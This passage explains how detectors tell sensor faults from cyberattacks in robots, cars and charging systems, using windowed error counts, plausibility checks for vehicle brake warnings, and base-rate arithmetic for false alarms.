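The difficulty is that nobody knows the true speed of the robot while it is driving, so the detector cannot tell directly whether a reading is wrong. It compares the sensors in pairs instead. Suppose that sensor 1 reads y₁ and sensor 2 reads y₂. If both were correct, each would be within its own error limit of the true speed, and they could differ by at most ε₁ + ε₂. So if

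|y₁ − y₂| > ε₁ + ε₂

at least one of them is wrong, although the detector does not know which.

A single disagreement of this kind does not matter, so the detector counts how many occur within the shorter of the two sensors' windows. If both sensors stay within their allowances, there can be at most e₁ + e₂ disagreements. If there are more, at least one sensor must have been wrong more often than its description permits, and the detector raises an alarm.

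To identify which sensor is under attack, the detector must assume a limit on how many sensors an attacker could control. With three sensors and at most one under attack, a sensor that conflicts too often with both of the others must be the attacked one, because otherwise both of the others would have to be under attack.

### A robot on grass, asphalt and snow

Park and colleagues tested this on the LandShark, an electric ground robot that can measure its speed ten times a second from its left wheels, its right wheels and satellite navigation. They first drove it in straight lines at one metre per second for four minutes, over grass, asphalt and snow, to learn how often each sensor was wrong.

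The number of readings counted as wrong depends on the error limit, ε. As ε is lowered, the count rises slowly while only real faults exceed the limit, then steeply once ordinary noise does too. ε was set near the point where the steep rise begins. For a window of 50 readings, or five seconds, this gave an ε of 0.195 metres per second and 11 permitted errors for the left wheels, and 0.19 metres per second and nine errors for satellite navigation. The two sensors may therefore differ by more than 0.385 metres per second in up to 20 of the last 50 readings without an alarm. If the robot loses its satellite signal for 1.5 seconds, that produces at most 15 disagreements and no alarm, but after 2.1 seconds there would be 21, which would trigger one.

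For the test, they recorded 17 more drives of about 50 seconds each and added false values to one sensor's data afterwards. In one attack they added a constant 0.8 metres per second, and in another a random amount between zero and 0.8. They compared three window lengths with an older method that judges every reading separately:

| Method | Earliest alarm after an attack begins | False alarms | Constant error detected | Random error detected |
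|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, single readings | 0.1 s | 0.06% | 62.7% | 4.9% |
| Window of 10 readings | 0.5 s | 0.64% | 99.7% | 36.1% |
| Window of 50 readings | 2.1 s | 0% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Window of 200 readings | 4.7 s | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages refer to individual checks, and the earliest alarm times follow from the permitted errors, assuming that the sensors agreed until the attack. The older method missed so much because any fault beyond its error limit sets off an alarm, so the limit must be wide enough to include a slipping wheel. The new method counts the slip as a permitted error and can use a tighter limit for everything else. With a long window, it had fewer false alarms and also detected more attacks, although reducing false alarms usually means missing more attacks. However, it was slower, and 4.7 seconds is a long time for a machine that may be heading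 for a wall.

These results have several limits. An error of 0.8 metres per second is very large for a robot whose limits were learned at one metre per second. The 17 drives lasted about 14 minutes in total. Every version of the detector almost completely missed a third attack, which Park and colleagues had designed to be stealthy.

The most important limit for telling faults from attacks is that the detector's definitions treat a permanent fault the same way as an attack, so a wheel sensor that somebody knocked out of line would count as "attacked". Park and colleagues point out that a robot should stop using such a sensor in either case, which is a good reason to raise an alarm but not to accuse anyone. The stated aim of the longer version, *Security of cyber-physical systems in the presence of transient sensor faults* (2017), is to distinguish faults from attacks, but the faults in its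 title are again the brief ones.

The permitted errors also depend on where the robot learned them. A robot that practised on asphalt would raise false alarms on ice, where its wheels slip more. Jo, Park and colleagues (2016) replaced the fixed values with ones that adapt to the system's operating mode in *Adaptive Transient Fault Model for Sensor Attack Detection*.

Waiting for a deviation to last before reacting can also prevent needless braking. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) tested cars whose laser scanners reported obstacles that did not exist. When the cars braked hard only for obstacles that appeared in at least three consecutive frames, false emergency braking fell by 63.7 per cent. The rule also delays braking for real obstacles. At ten frames a second, the third frame comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and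 a car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres in that time.

### Testing on harmless changes

Some recent tests include unusual but harmless events as well as attacks.

For example, a driver charging an electric car may decide to leave at five instead of seven, so the car needs its electricity sooner. An attacker could cause the same change by altering the charging request. *Benchmarking Cyberattack Detection in Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure with Benign User Updates* (2026) tested detectors on both kinds of change. The best model accepted 41 of 42 harmless updates that it had not seen in training, and its final version accepted all nine in a separate test. It detected about 70 per cent of the attacks, and the rate was similar before and after a harmless update.

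All nine harmless updates were accepted, but with so few, the true acceptance rate could still be as low as 70 per cent.

### Honest drivers who brake hard

Cars can also warn each other by radio. An emergency brake warning tells the vehicles behind that a car is braking hard, possibly before their drivers can see it. A hijacked car could send a false warning and make the others brake unnecessarily.

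Ka, Yeke and colleagues (2026) write in *MIRAGE* that existing detectors apply general plausibility checks to every message and so raise false alarms in normal driving. Such checks are a particular problem in emergencies. Suppose a detector rejects any message reporting a deceleration above 6 m/s², because drivers rarely brake that hard. The Volvo in Tempe could brake at about 9 m/s². If it did, the detector would reject its accurate warning in the kind of emergency engineers designed the warning for.

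MIRAGE activates only when an emergency brake warning arrives. It then checks whether the sender's next positions fit those of a car that has really braked. It also uses a standard model of how drivers follow one another to limit how sharply the receiving car reacts, so a false warning does less harm even if the detector misses it.

In tests with two kinds of false warning, MIRAGE achieved an F1 score of 0.922. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect, so it does not show which error was more common. Given 100 false warnings, a detector would score 0.922 if it caught them all but also rejected 17 honest warnings, which drivers would then not see. It would score about the same if it rejected no honest warnings but let about 15 false ones through to drivers.

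Test data for such systems have become more realistic. *VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026) simulates traffic in the German city of Ingolstadt with normal, cautious and aggressive drivers, faulty sensors and 15 types of attack, including feigned braking. An aggressive driver who brakes late and hard is a useful test case because a detector should not flag that driver as an attacker. *IPEK* (2026), a system that lets cars rate each other's reports, assumes that an honest car may misjudge an event, especially a distant one. But it also assumes that every message within range arrives reliably, so its tests leave out lost and late messages, the kind of fault that affected the AUTOSAR brake assistant.

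*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) describes a related system that compares the position a car reports with its distance as estimated from the strength or other features of its radio signal. The estimate is noisy, so some honest reports fail the check. In early tests, a version that penalised the sender for each failure lowered the trust scores of honest cars, so the final version drops the report without penalising the sender.

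Suppose noise makes one in 20 of an honest car's reports fail, and each failure lowers the car's trust score by 0.1 points while each success raises it by 0.005. Over 20 reports, the car loses 0.1 points and gains only 0.095, so its score slowly falls even though it never lies. If the system just drops the failed report and leaves the score unchanged, the other 19 still get through.

### When attackers are rare

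Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of malicious agents but also reports 1 per cent of honest ones. Among 100,000 agents, the result is:

| | 100 malicious agents | 99,900 honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 999 |
| No alarm | 1 | 98,901 |

There are 1,098 alarms, and 99 of them are real:

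99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9 per cent

An alarm is still useful, because it raises the probability that an agent is malicious from 0.1 to 9 per cent. That may justify a closer look or a temporary restriction. But treating each alarm as proof would mean accusing ten honest suppliers for every dishonest one.

Detecting every attacker would raise the share of real alarms only to 9.1 per cent, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent would raise it to about 50 per cent. If a storm pushes the false alarm rate up to 10 per cent, only one alarm in 100 is real.

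Test data can hide this problem. In *VeReMi NextGen*, 20 per cent of the vehicles are attackers, so 96 per cent of the example detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 9 per cent on a road where one vehicle in 1,000 is malicious. Hermann and colleagues have good reason to include so many attackers, because researchers need enough attacks to compare detectors. But the share of correct alarms in such a test is a poor guide to the share on the road. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting detection and false alarm rates separately, so that an operator can repeat the calculation with a realistic proportion of attackers.

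A second check can remove many false alarms. If every agent that sets off an alarm goes through another detector with the same error rates, about 98 malicious agents and ten honest ones remain, so 91 per cent of the final alarms are real. This works only if the two detectors do not share a weakness. Ariane 5's two guidance units shared one, and a gust that pushes a drone off course would set off two position detectors at once.

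The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* does this for energy systems by matching physical measurements with computer logs, using patterns based on expert knowledge of the equipment. For the drone, a log could help tell an attack from wind by showing whether anyone had changed its route or its software just before it left its course.
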